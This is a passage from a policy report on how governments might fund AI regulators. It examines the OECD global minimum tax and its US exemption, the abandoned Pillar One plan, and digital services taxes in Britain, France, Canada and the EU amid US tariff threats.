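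Irish leniency would do less damage under the AI Act than under data protection law. The EU's AI Office supervises ChatGPT directly, and each national authority can act against AI systems sold in its own market, wherever the seller is based. For personal data, OpenAI's move to Dublin made the Irish commission its lead EU regulator. If the commission is slow to investigate how ChatGPT uses personal data, a German or Spanish regulator can usually do little on its own unless the case is urgent.

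## The global minimum tax and the exemption for US companies

The global minimum tax lets governments charge large multinationals about 15 percent in every country where they book profit, which makes profit shifting less rewarding. Since January 2026, groups headquartered in the United States, including most frontier AI developers, have been exempt from two of its three rules. Even with the exemption, the OECD expects the tax to raise $91 billion to $155 billion a year. Little of that will reach countries that only buy AI services from abroad.

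### Three ways to collect a top-up tax

More than 135 countries and territories agreed on the outline of the tax in October 2021. None has to adopt it, but each must accept that the others may apply it to its companies. The tax covers groups whose revenue exceeded €750 million in at least two of the previous four years, so a fast-growing AI developer can stay outside the rules for a year or two after passing that level. Because governments calculate the tax country by country, a company that loses money worldwide can still owe top-up tax where a subsidiary is profitable.

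Three sets of governments can collect the top-up tax, in a fixed order:

- The country where the group books the profit has the first claim, through a domestic top-up tax.
- If that country does not charge one, the parent company's country can collect the money under the income inclusion rule.
- If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule. Half of each country's share depends on how many of the group's employees work there, and half on how much of its buildings and equipment is there.

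The last rule is a backstop, which countries could apply from 2025, according to RegFollower. Together the rules give a low-tax country a reason to charge 15 percent itself, because if it keeps its rate at 5 percent, a company there may still pay the difference to another government.

### The tax on €100 million of profit

Suppose a group books €100 million of profit in a country that taxes it at 5 percent, which is 10 percentage points below the minimum. The top-up applies only to the profit left after subtracting an amount based on payroll and physical assets, which is meant to spare companies that do real work in the country. This exclusion begins at 10 percent of payroll and 8 percent of the value of those assets, and both rates fall to 5 percent over ten years (Fuest and Neumeier 2022).

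If the subsidiary has a payroll of €120 million and assets of €100 million, it can exclude €20 million of profit in the first year. The top-up tax is 10 percent of the remaining €80 million, or €8 million. The group pays €13 million in total, a rate of 13 percent, which is below the nominal minimum of 15 percent. After ten years, the subsidiary could exclude only €11 million for the same payroll and assets, and the top-up would rise to €8.9 million.

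The exclusion depends on staff and equipment, so it varies widely across the AI business. A subsidiary that owns the rights to a model but has no staff or equipment can exclude nothing and owes €10 million. The owner of a data center with a book value of €1 billion can exclude €50 million of profit a year, even at the final rate of 5 percent.

If only France and Spain apply the undertaxed profits rule to this group, they divide the €8 million between them. If France has 80 percent of the group's employees in the two countries and 60 percent of its assets there, it would get the average of those shares, 70 percent, or €5.6 million. A country where the group has customers but no staff or equipment would get nothing.

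The minimum tax reduces the reward for profit shifting without removing it. Moving €100 million of profit from France, which charges 25 percent, to a shell company in a country that charges 5 percent used to save €20 million. The minimum tax adds a €10 million top-up, so the move now saves €10 million.

### From American support to a "revenge tax"

The United States helped create the tax. Talks had stalled until President Biden's administration backed a minimum rate in 2021, according to Fair Tax Mark's *The global minimum tax is bruised but very much alive and kicking*. But Congress never adopted the OECD rules, and in 2022 it passed a different minimum tax. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump declared that the deal had "no force or effect" in the United States.

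Republicans objected most strongly to the undertaxed profits rule, because it could let other governments tax profit that American companies earn at home. A company with $100 million of US profit owes $21 million in federal tax before credits. If it has $9 million in research credits, it pays $12 million, or 12 percent, and other countries could collect up to $3 million to bring the total to the 15 percent minimum. A temporary exemption protected such profits until the end of 2025. AI developers do a lot of research, so once they are profitable they could be among the companies most exposed to the rule.

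The Treasury also stood to lose revenue. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation had forecast that US receipts would fall by $122 billion between 2023 and 2033 if the rest of the world adopted the tax and the United States did not. One reason is that American companies can subtract much of the tax they pay abroad from what they owe at home.

In 2025 House Republicans put Section 899, a "revenge tax," into their tax bill. It would have raised US taxes on companies and individuals from countries whose taxes Washington considered unfair. Critics in Europe opposed it, as did American and international investors, according to Bloomberg Tax's *The Global Minimum Tax Isn’t Dead After GOP Bill* (2025).

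In June 2025 the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, reached an understanding that American companies would be exempt from two of the three rules. Some of the other six governments had already put those two rules into law. In return, the Trump administration would ask Congress to drop Section 899, a proposed tax, and Congress did so.

### The side-by-side arrangement

The 147 members of the OECD-led negotiating group turned this understanding into detailed rules on January 5, 2026. Starting that year, a corporate group headquartered in the US can choose to have its top-up tax set to zero under the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule. The exemption covers its operations everywhere, including in tax havens.

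Domestic top-up taxes still apply to American groups. The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) requires each country to calculate its domestic top-up without subtracting any tax the United States charges the parent on the same profit. The United States must credit that top-up against its own tax, as it would other foreign income taxes. The country where the company books the profit therefore keeps the first right to tax it.

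To qualify for the exemption, the parent's country must have a corporate tax rate of at least 20 percent and a 15 percent minimum tax, which it can base on the profit companies report in their accounts. It must also tax the income of foreign subsidiaries before they pay it out to the parent. There must be no material risk that its multinationals pay less than 15 percent on their domestic profits overall, or on their "collective foreign operations". These conditions closely follow US law. Other countries can apply in 2027 or 2028.

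The package also contains a concession for companies from any country. Tax breaks based on spending or physical production can count as tax paid, up to 5.5 percent of payroll or of the yearly depreciation of tangible assets, whichever is larger. If a company buys €1 billion of servers and writes them off evenly over five years, depreciation is €200 million a year, so up to €11 million of tax breaks can count each year. Governments can therefore still use tax breaks to compete for data centers.

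### How the US minimum taxes differ

The United States has two minimum taxes. One, the corporate alternative minimum tax, charges 15 percent of the profit companies report in their accounts, with adjustments, but only if their profits average more than $1 billion a year. Research and other credits can then reduce the bill.

The other tax, known as NCTI, applies to the income of American companies' foreign subsidiaries. Since 2026, it has been 12.6 percent of that income, minus 90 percent of the income tax the subsidiaries pay abroad. A company generally owes nothing more once its average foreign rate reaches 14 percent. Unlike the OECD rules, NCTI no longer excludes a return on physical assets, which makes it stricter for companies with factories or data centers abroad.

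The US minimum tax is also looser because it adds foreign income together, which matters more for profit shifting. A company can use the high tax it pays in France to cancel the US tax on profit in a haven such as Bermuda. The OECD rules calculate the rate separately for each country, so French tax does not reduce the top-up tax on profit in Bermuda.

### The same profit with a US parent

The table applies the US rules to the same €100 million, with €20 million excluded from any OECD top-up. In two cases, the group also earns €100 million in France, where it pays 25 percent. All amounts shown are tax on the profit in the low-tax country.

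| Case | Low-tax country collects | Parent's country collects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| German parent, no domestic top-up | €5 million | €8 million | €13 million |
| US parent, domestic top-up | €13 million | €0.9 million | €13.9 million |
| US parent, no domestic top-up | €5 million | €8.1 million | €13.1 million |
| US parent with French profit, domestic top-up | €13 million | €0 | €13 million |
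| US parent with French profit, no domestic top-up | €5 million | €0 | €5 million |

An American group with no other foreign profit pays about as much as a German one. The American group has a real advantage only in the last case, where its €30 million of foreign tax is more than enough to cancel the US tax on both profits, so nobody collects the missing €8 million. About €82 million of French profit would have been enough to cancel that US tax. Before the exemption, France could have claimed some of the €8 million under the undertaxed profits rule.

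The exemption's cost therefore depends on how many low-tax countries charge a domestic top-up. Tim Sarson of the accounting firm KPMG said in Bloomberg Tax's *Global Minimum Tax Rule May Prevent US Edge Under G7 Deal* (2025) that Pillar Two has already had its effect where they do. But the exemption also weakens the reason to charge one. Before the exemption, if a haven repealed its top-up, other governments would have collected the money, whereas now the haven can offer many American groups a genuinely low rate.

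A domestic top-up tax counts under the OECD rules only if it applies consistently to American and other groups, so such a haven could not safely exempt only American companies. If it repealed the tax for everyone, European countries and Japan could collect the top-up on their own groups instead. A haven that hosts mainly American companies has the most to gain from repeal.

### Revenue forecasts and first results

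The OECD has lowered its forecast since 2023, but the tax still raises a large sum. The estimates below are for the whole world.

| Estimate | Revenue per year |
|---|---|
| OECD forecast, January 2023 | $220 billion |
| EU Tax Observatory, October 2023, after loopholes | $136 billion |
| OECD forecast, 2024 | $155–192 billion |
| OECD estimate for 2024, the first year | $90–124 billion |
| OECD forecast, July 2026, with the exemption | $91–155 billion |

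The EU Tax Observatory, a research group, estimated that a 15 percent tax without loopholes could raise about $270 billion, according to Fortune (2023). *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (2024) uses an economic model in which the tax raises $136 billion, similar to the Observatory's lower estimate.

The midpoint of the OECD's forecast range fell from about $174 billion in 2024 to $123 billion in 2026. The exemption explains only part of the drop, because the OECD also used newer data and accounted for which countries had adopted the tax. EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026) notes that the new forecast also includes the January concession on tax breaks.

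The estimate for 2024 is based on company accounts, not on tax receipts. *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax* compares multinationals with revenue just above €750 million, the threshold for the tax, with those just below it. Tax rates rose by 1 to 2 percentage points more in the first group, and the OECD used that difference to estimate how much the tax raised worldwide. This is a sensible way to separate the tax's effect from other events, but companies near the threshold may be a poor guide to Alphabet or Microsoft, whose revenue is hundreds of times larger.

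Michel (2026), in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points*, argues that the tax raised about a third of what the OECD had projected in 2023. He compares the tax's share of corporate tax revenue, which was projected at 9 percent and estimated at 2.4 to 3.4 percent for 2024. The shortfall was smaller in dollars, at about half the projected amount, because total corporate tax revenue had grown. The first year is also an incomplete test, because the undertaxed profits rule was not yet in force and many countries adopted the tax later. Thomas reported for Reuters that more than 60 countries had adopted it by July 2026, though Michel counts about 55.

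Michel also expects investment to fall by about 8 percent, which he calculates by applying other researchers' estimates to a tax increase of 1.7 percentage points. The OECD found no significant fall in investment or jobs in 2024. Neither result is conclusive, because companies plan large projects years ahead and would have changed few of them by 2024.

Most of the evidence on profit shifting still comes from models. Using one, the OECD (2026) estimates that the tax should eventually reduce profit shifting by 22.6 to 44.6 percent, compared with about half in its earlier model-based forecast, *The Global Minimum Tax and the Taxation of MNE Profit* (2024). The study of company accounts measured the total tax that groups paid, so it cannot show whether they moved profit out of havens.

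### Which countries gain

Most companies' first full returns, for 2024, were due by the end of June 2026, so many national figures are still forecasts. Ireland's long-term forecast of €3 billion a year is about €550 per person. For Slovakia, a country of similar size, *Global Minimum Tax and Profit Shifting* (2025) used detailed tax records to estimate a gain of about €118 million, or €22 per person. Top-up taxes supply €53 million of that, mostly on profit that companies already report in Slovakia, and the rest comes from Slovakia's ordinary corporate tax.

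The Slovak gain is small, but it would cover the €4 million annual cost of a 40-person AI authority almost thirty times over. If corporate tax revenue in the hypothetical country with a GDP of $1 trillion rose by 3.2 to 5.4 percent, the increase the OECD forecasts worldwide, the country would gain about $1.3 billion to $2.2 billion a year. A $100 million AI regulator would cost less than a tenth of that.

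The tax havens Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect large windfalls, according to Financial Times reporting summarized by Speck (2026) in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* Guernsey's treasury lead said that fewer than 10 percent of multinationals were leaving because of the higher tax. *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* had predicted that havens would lose overall because companies would shift less profit to them. Companies may need more time to move. John Vella, a tax specialist at Oxford, told the Financial Times that companies would want to see how the rules settle.

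### The dispute over the exemption

The US Treasury argues that the arrangement respects each country's sovereignty, because the United States taxes American companies' worldwide operations and other countries tax the business done within their borders. It also says the exemption preserves the value of the research credit. The sovereignty argument is a reasonable objection to the undertaxed profits rule, since France has a weak claim to profit that an American company earns in California. It is less convincing for profit in a tax haven, where the company may do almost no business and the US tax may be zero.

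The OECD accepted the exemption to keep the rest of the system. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* stresses that every country, and developing countries in particular, can still tax the profit in its territory first. Without a deal, the United States might have revived Section 899, and other governments might have repealed the minimum tax rather than face retaliation.

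European critics worry about fairness to their own companies. Funcas' *Global Minimum Tax in Flux* (2025) warns of an uneven playing field and lower tax revenue in the EU. The German and American groups in the table show how this could happen. If the haven has no domestic top-up, the German group pays €13 million. The American group pays €5 million if it also has enough French profit, which leaves it €8 million more for research or lower prices.

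Zorka Milin of the Financial Accountability and Corporate Transparency Coalition, an American campaign group, warned in 2025 that the exemption could restart a "race to the bottom" in tax rates. She later said the final package "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the tax, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*.

Removing American companies from the OECD's data made the tax's measured effect larger, which shows that the first-year rules affected them less than other companies. Michel therefore thinks the exemption costs other countries little. But the data end before the undertaxed profits rule took effect, so they cannot be used to estimate how much that rule would later have raised from American companies.

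The exemption looks acceptable as long as most low-tax countries keep their domestic top-up taxes. The negotiating group has promised to review the evidence by 2029, checking whether companies are moving their headquarters to escape the tax and whether profits are rising in havens without a top-up tax. It has not agreed on a remedy, and because it normally decides by consensus, the United States could block one.

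### Developments since January 2026

G7 finance ministers endorsed the arrangement in May 2026. Each country must still write the exemption into its own law, which will probably take several years, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Carve-Out From Global Tax Deal Creates Accounting Headaches* (2026). The exemption does not cover earlier years. Amgen, GE Aerospace and Mastercard were among the American companies that had to pay extra tax for 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Firms Likely to See Relief From Global Minimum Tax Dilemma* (2026).

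The United States has been weakening the corporate alternative minimum tax, one of the taxes that earned it the exemption. Bloomberg Law's *US Book-Tax Reg Changes Won’t Affect Global Deal, Treasury Says* (2026) reports that the Treasury plans to ease the tax, but that one of its officials called the country "permanently qualified". The agreement gives less certainty than that, because a country must report major changes to its tax rules within three months, and the other members then decide how to respond.

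Companies are also unsure how long the exemption will last. Corporate tax officials told Bloomberg Tax that a president elected in 2028 might support the global tax (*Companies Like US Carve-Out From Global Tax, But Still Worry*, 2026). Bloomberg Tax also reports that some multinationals are restructuring to owe less under the existing rules (*Corporates Can Find Ways to Maneuver Around Global Minimum Tax*, 2026).

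### The failed plan to reallocate taxing rights

Pillar One, another part of the 2021 agreement, would have done more for countries that import AI services. It would have let a country tax part of a foreign company's profit because the company had customers there, even if it had no office or staff there.

The plan covered multinationals with revenue above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10 percent. Countries would have shared the right to tax a quarter of the profit above that margin, according to where the company made its sales. For example, a company with €50 billion in revenue and €15 billion in profit has €10 billion in profit above the 10 percent margin, so countries would have shared the right to tax €2.5 billion. A country with 2 percent of the company's sales could have taxed €50 million and, at a 25 percent rate, collected €12.5 million.

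The tax from one such company would pay for three 40-person AI authorities. The plan would have raised money from Alphabet and Microsoft but not from OpenAI, which would have owed nothing while it was losing money.

The OECD published a draft treaty in October 2023. It could not take effect without the United States, because so many of the companies it covered were American, and US ratification required a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Negotiators missed their June 2024 deadline for signing it, and Trump's January 2025 order rejected this part of the deal too.

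In May 2026 the G7 ministers called for more work on taxing the digital economy, with a progress report by the end of the year. The countries in the OECD-led group have since asked the OECD to draw up a plan for it, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*. The draft treaty would also have required its members to withdraw their digital services taxes. Because it never took effect, governments that wanted revenue from foreign technology companies could keep them, at the risk of American retaliation.

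## Digital services taxes in Canada and Europe

A digital services tax lets a country tax large technology companies on their revenue from its users, even if they book their profit elsewhere. Britain's raises about £800 million a year, more than 13 times AISI's planned annual budget. But neither the British nor the French tax clearly covers chatbot subscriptions. President Trump has also threatened a 100 percent tariff on countries that impose such taxes. Canada gave up its tax in June 2025 to restart trade talks with the United States, and got little else in return.

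### Why countries tax revenue

Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profit only if the company has a fixed place of business there, such as an office. A search engine can earn billions from a country's users without one. If it has a local subsidiary, it can move most of the subsidiary's profit abroad through royalties. Revenue is harder to move because it depends on where the users are. Governments had another reason to tax revenue, which is that treaties mainly restrict taxes on income.

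The drawback is that a tax on revenue is the same whatever a company's costs are. The table shows a 3 percent tax on €100 million of revenue, before any other taxes.

| Profit margin | Profit before the tax | Digital services tax | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | €40 million | €3 million | 7.5 percent |
| 10 percent | €10 million | €3 million | 30 percent |
| 3 percent | €3 million | €3 million | 100 percent |
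| Loss of 20 percent | -€20 million | €3 million | The loss grows to €23 million |

A digital services tax takes a small share of the profits of a company as profitable as Google, but a large share of the profits of a marketplace with thin margins. American companies generally cannot subtract it from their US tax, although they can subtract foreign income taxes.

Under Britain's digital services tax, a company with a very low margin on its British digital services can reduce its tax by choosing a calculation based on that margin, and it owes nothing on services that lose money.

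### Canada's tax and its withdrawal

Canada's Digital Services Tax Act took effect in June 2024. Canada had agreed to delay the tax while countries negotiated Pillar One, the plan to let them tax part of a foreign company's profit, but in 2023 it refused to wait any longer.

Canada's digital services tax was 3 percent of revenue from online marketplaces, online advertising, social media and the sale of user data. It applied to groups with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million and more than C$20 million a year in Canadian digital revenue, and it exempted the first C$20 million. A company with C$1.02 billion in Canadian digital revenue would have owed C$30 million a year.

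The law also applied retroactively from January 2022, so the first payment, due on June 30, 2025, would have covered three years. American companies would have owed about US$2 billion, according to press reports. The Parliamentary Budget Officer, who advises Canada's legislature, had estimated in 2023 that the tax would raise C$7.2 billion over five years. The government's 2024 estimate was C$5.9 billion.

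In August 2024, the Biden administration started a formal dispute under the North American trade agreement over Canada's digital services tax. On June 27, 2025, three days before the payment was due, Trump broke off all trade talks with Canada and said he would soon set a new tariff. Two days later, Canada announced that it would drop the tax. Prime Minister Mark Carney did this to restart the talks, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Stands by Digital Tax After Canada Bows to Trump Pressure* (2025). The government stopped collection immediately and put the repeal into a budget bill that November.

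The talks resumed, with a target of July 21 for a deal. The two sides missed it, and on August 1 Trump raised the tariff on Canadian goods not covered by the North American trade agreement from 25 to 35 percent. In October he ended the talks again, this time over a television advertisement by the province of Ontario.

Canada may still have avoided something worse, because Trump could have ended the exemption from American tariffs that most Canadian exports kept under the trade agreement. But Canada gave up a tax worth more than C$1 billion a year without a written promise on tariffs. By contrast, the American government dropped its "revenge tax" only after the other G7 countries had agreed to the minimum-tax exemption.

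Canada gave its AI Safety Institute an initial budget of C$50 million over five years. By the Parliamentary Budget Officer's estimate, the lost digital services tax would have raised 144 times as much. The institute's budget was small enough that Canada could afford it with or without the tax.

### Britain's tax

Since April 2020, Britain has taxed the revenue that search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users at 2 percent. The tax applies to groups with more than £500 million in worldwide revenue from these services and more than £25 million from British users, and it exempts the first £25 million. Like Canada, Britain meant the tax to last only until countries agreed on new international rules, as Chatham House's *Putting the Digital Services Tax on the table in US negotiations* (2025) explains.

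Britain's digital services tax raised £358 million in its first year, about 90 percent of it from five business groups, according to Parliament's spending watchdog. It now raises about £800 million a year, according to TaxWatch, a British research group. Tax Justice UK's *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026), a letter from campaign groups to the prime minister, cites a Treasury finding that the tax has little error or fraud and minimal administration costs.

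Britain could pay for AISI's planned £60 million a year with 7.5 percent of the £800 million it receives from its digital services tax, or for a £100 million budget with 12.5 percent. But the tax provides less than 0.07 percent of the £1,232 billion that the government raised in 2025/26, according to *Tax statistics* (Keep, 2026). If Britain dropped the tax, it could still easily afford AISI, though the Treasury would have to replace the £800 million.

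Britain resisted the pressure that Canada gave in to, and kept its digital services tax when it agreed to a trade deal with the United States in May 2025. The deal left a 10 percent tariff on most British goods. Trump gave other reasons for the Canadian tariffs, including drug smuggling, so the comparison does not show that keeping the tax helps a country.

Canada also had more to lose than Britain. Each country's tax was worth roughly US$1 billion a year, but in 2024 the United States bought about $412 billion of goods from Canada and $68 billion from Britain. Britain's tax was therefore equal to about 1.6 percent of its goods exports to the United States, and Canada's to about 0.25 percent.

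### Whether the taxes cover AI services

The British and French laws predate ChatGPT and describe businesses that connect users with each other or with advertisers, while a chatbot mostly connects a user with a model.

Britain's Finance Act 2020 defines a social media service as one that lets users share content with each other and has a main purpose of promoting interaction between them. An online marketplace must let users sell things to other users. Neither definition fits an ordinary chatbot. The Act does not define a search engine, but it excludes tools that search only one website or closely related ones. A chatbot that looks up answers across the web could arguably qualify as a search engine. The tax would then apply to its subscriptions as well as its advertising, because the law covers all revenue connected with the service.

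France charges a 3 percent tax on revenue from two kinds of service. The first is digital interfaces that let users find and interact with each other, except those that mainly supply digital content. The second is advertising targeted using data about the viewer, along with the sale of user data for that purpose. The tax applies to groups whose revenue from these services exceeds €750 million worldwide and €25 million in France.

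The table applies these definitions to AI products. Some of the answers would need a ruling from the tax authorities or a court.

| Source of revenue | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot subscriptions | Only if the chatbot counts as a search engine | No |
| Businesses' paid access to a model | No | No |
| Advertising next to AI answers in a search engine | Yes | Yes, if targeted with user data |
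| Advertising in a separate chatbot | Only if the chatbot counts as a search engine | Yes, if targeted with user data |

The taxes therefore apply to Google's AI answers when they carry advertising, but largely do not apply to what OpenAI and Anthropic sell. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026, and the taxes could apply to more of its revenue as it sells more of them. In France, an advertisement chosen based on what the user has just typed would probably count as targeted.

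The most important gap in these taxes is businesses' paid access to AI models, because this is how a firm would replace employees with an AI service. In a letter, the campaign group Tax Justice UK calls on the British government to close the gap by extending its digital services tax to AI companies.

If British customers spent £2 billion a year on AI services from three foreign companies, and each company's first £25 million were exempt, a 2 percent tax would raise £38.5 million, nearly two thirds of AISI's planned budget. But OpenAI has been losing money and might pay nothing under the British rule for low margins. To be sure of collecting the money, Parliament would have to exclude AI services from that rule, and young companies would then pay the tax even while losing money.

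Even a broad digital services tax would replace little of the revenue lost from taxes on work. When a firm replaces $100 of wages with a foreign AI service, the state can lose about $47 in tax, and a 3 percent digital services tax would recover only $3 of it.

### The 100 percent tariff threat

Trump had already said in April 2026 that the United States would "probably put a big tariff on the UK" if it kept its digital services tax, according to City AM's *Trump threatens UK tariffs over digital tax row*. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Defends Digital Services Tax as Fair Amid Trump Tariff Threat* (2026) reports that the UK Treasury called the tax fair and proportionate.

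On June 26 Trump widened the threat, writing on social media that any country that imposed a digital services tax on American companies would "immediately be met with a 100% TARIFF" on all its goods. The tariff would override existing trade deals, according to Associated Press' *Trump threatens 100% tariff penalty over digital services taxes* (2026). Stan's *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (2026) notes that the EU had ratified its own deal only a day earlier. That deal caps the tariff on most EU exports at 15 percent.

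Trump's post singled out European countries that were close to introducing a digital services tax but did not name them. About half of the OECD's European members have proposed, announced or introduced one, according to Tax Foundation figures in CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*. It was also unclear whether the threat covered countries that had taxed digital revenue for years, such as Britain and France. But Trump had separately threatened France in mid-June with a 100 percent tariff on its wine and champagne.

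A 100 percent tariff would double the cost of importing a product if its pre-tariff price stayed the same. If the tariff halved American purchases of British goods, British exporters would lose about $34 billion in sales a year, while the digital services tax in dispute raises about $1 billion. Business groups warned that a dispute could cost British manufacturers billions, according to *UK firms ‘bracing for change’ as Trump revives tariff threat* (Koopman, 2026).

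### Legal limits on the tariffs

Trump cannot easily impose such a tariff immediately. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law behind most of his 2025 tariffs, does not authorize tariffs. The ruling ended the 35 percent tariff on Canada, less than eight months after Canada gave up its tax. Three other laws could apply to a dispute over digital taxes.

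| Law | Highest tariff | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Trade Act of 1974, Section 122 | 15 percent | A serious balance-of-payments problem; expires after 150 days unless Congress extends it |
| Tariff Act of 1930, Section 338 | 50 percent | The country discriminates against American commerce |
| Trade Act of 1974, Section 301 | No fixed limit | An investigation finds that a foreign policy is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce |

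Only Section 301 allows a 100 percent tariff, and the US Trade Representative must investigate first. The investigation of France's digital tax took about five months in 2019 and ended with a proposal for tariffs of up to 100 percent on $2.4 billion of French goods. The Trade Representative later reduced the proposal to 25 percent on $1.3 billion of goods, and never collected the tariffs.

In January 2021 the office found that Britain's tax was discriminatory too. It then set tariffs of 25 percent on $887 million of British goods, suspended them immediately and dropped them after the international agreement that October. The office had tried to match the tariffs roughly to the revenue from the taxes. A 100 percent tariff on all British goods would in theory collect more than 60 times what the tax raises each year, which would be much harder to defend as proportionate.

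The law slows the president down, but he can still impose tariffs. In July the United States used Section 301 to put tariffs of 10 to 12.5 percent on dozens of economies, citing forced labor, according to 冯 (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*. In November the Trade Representative's office found that industrial overcapacity in 14 economies also met the Section 301 test (USTR, 2026). *U.S. Targets China, EU with New Tariffs Citing Overcapacity* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the United States plans new tariffs on the EU, China and others as a result. A government that keeps its digital tax can therefore face a higher tariff for a different official reason.

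### What governments have done since June

The European Commission answered the June threat the same day. A spokesman said the EU would respond "swiftly and decisively" to tariffs and called taxes on technology companies non-discriminatory.

Britain has been more accommodating. Days before Andy Burnham became prime minister, British diplomats assured Trump officials that he would not target American technology firms, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). In August Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said that Trump's tariff threats were "not a bluff", according to The Spectator's *Will Britain back down on the digital services tax?* (2026). The next day, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026) reported that Britain had signalled it was willing to reconsider the tax.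 In late September Britain still had the tax but was willing to discuss American concerns.

The pressure may also be stopping other taxes. Armstrong (2026), in *Warehouse tax ‘dropped over fears of Trump trade war’*, reports a claim that Burnham's government dropped a so-called warehouse tax because it feared a trade war. If the claim is correct, the threat has already cost Britain revenue from a tax that was not a digital services tax.

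Digital services taxes have been spreading elsewhere in Europe. Tax Justice UK wrote in September that Italy had expanded its tax and that France and Poland were considering similar steps. France's National Assembly had voted in October 2025 to double the rate to 6 percent, but the change did not become law.

In November 2026 António Costa, who chairs meetings of EU leaders, proposed the largest plan, a 3 percent tax across the EU to help pay for its 2028–2034 budget. According to *Digital Services Tax* (2026), a statement by the technology trade association CCIA, it would replace the corporate charge that the Commission proposed in 2025 and raise €5.9 billion a year. It would cover advertising, marketplaces and the sale of user data, so it would not apply to AI subscriptions either.

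CCIA objects that companies would pay an EU-wide digital services tax in addition to national ones. In France the combined rate would be 6 percent of revenue, which is 60 percent of profit for a company with a 10 percent margin. EU governments could avoid this by letting companies subtract one tax from the other.

The US State Department rejected a proposed European tax on Big Tech. Kitson (2026), in *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*, reports that Spain, Denmark, Italy and France have renewed their support for digital taxes and that Germany is open to them. Sweden, Malta, the Netherlands and Ireland are reluctant, and any one of them could block the plan.

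Ireland has two reasons to object. The business association Ibec warned Irish prime minister Micheál Martin of a "severe risk" that the tax would provoke Trump, according to The Irish Times' *‘Severe risk’ proposed EU digital tax provokes Trump, business lobby warns Martin* (2026). The tax could also reduce Irish revenue directly. If an Irish subsidiary paid €100 million in digital tax and deducted it from its profit, Ireland would lose up to €15 million in corporation tax.

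### Whether the taxes discriminate

American critics complain that governments design these taxes to fall on American companies. The Spectator notes that the British tax falls almost entirely on such companies. High revenue thresholds exempt most local competitors, and the choice of which services to tax matters as much. Europe has few large search engines or social networks, so most big European companies don't owe taxes on those services.

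The defense against the charge of discrimination is that the rules are the same for everyone. A British search engine with Google's revenue would pay what Google pays. A high revenue threshold also avoids the expense of collecting small amounts from thousands of companies. CCIA itself weakens the charge slightly by saying that the EU tax would also hit "many EU champions", including retailers and media groups.

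The US government is right that these taxes fall mostly on American companies, but that alone does not prove discrimination. In a country whose own oil companies are small, a tax on large oil producers would also fall mostly on foreign companies. The evidence of intent to discriminate is stronger in France, where politicians promoted the measure as a "GAFA tax", after Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon. A government could answer the complaint by lowering the revenue thresholds and taxing more industries, but more of its own companies would then have to pay.

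### Who bears the tax

Companies have openly passed on some of the cost. In 2020 Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2 percent, so a typical fee of 15 percent of the sale price became 15.3 percent. Google added 2 percent to the price of advertisements shown in Britain. In October 2024 it introduced a 2.5 percent surcharge in Canada, eight months before the first tax payment was due.

In a 2019 study for CCIA, Deloitte predicted that large technology companies would bear only about 5 percent of the cost of the French tax, and that consumers and businesses using the platforms would bear the rest. CCIA opposed the tax, and Deloitte made the forecast before anyone could observe the tax's effect on prices.

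A company can add a surcharge for the tax and still bear the cost itself. Suppose advertisers have £1,000 to spend on 100 advertising slots, which Google sells by auction, and Google adds a 2 percent surcharge. If the advertisers keep to their budget, they will bid about £980 and pay about £20 in surcharge. They get the same advertisements for the same money, and Google keeps about £980 after tax. Advertisers bear the cost only if they increase their budgets. Sellers on Amazon have less room to respond because Amazon sets its fees directly.

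A chatbot company that passed on the full 2 percent tax would add 40 pence to a £20 monthly subscription. It might absorb the tax instead if customers could easily switch to a rival or use a free version.

### Taxing where users are

Britain justified its tax by arguing that users help create the value of a digital service. People write the posts that attract others to a social network, and their searches help improve a search engine. The argument is weaker for chatbots. Users' conversations may help train later models, but a subscriber mainly buys a product that engineers built in another country, much like an imported car, and countries do not usually tax a foreign carmaker's profit just because their residents buy its cars.

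The better reason to tax AI where its users are is practical. Developers can choose where to keep the rights to a model, but a French hospital that uses the model stays in France. Value-added tax has the same advantage, and it does not penalize low margins or single out an industry. But businesses can usually reclaim value-added tax, whereas a digital services tax could also raise money from the AI services they buy, though it would make those services more expensive.

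A supervisory fee would be a less risky way to pay for an AI regulator, because about 0.2 percent of the leading developers' revenue could be enough, but Washington might object to a fee too. *Trump threatens "big tariff" on UK over digital tax* (Coates, 2026) reports that Trump complained about digital regulations as well as digital taxes in August 2025. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* reports that he announced an investigation of the EU in July 2026 over its fines on technology companies. A country without a digital services tax can therefore still face tariffs for enforcing its own rules.

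## Kenya and other countries that import AI services

Kenya uses AI widely but hosts no leading developer, so most of the profit from the AI it buys is earned abroad. Its tax on foreign digital companies raised KSh 1.6 billion, about $12 million, in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026. That is more than twice what a modest AI regulator would cost. Kenya has no AI regulator, and a Senate committee has recommended shelving the bill that would create one.

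### Kenya's revenue and debt

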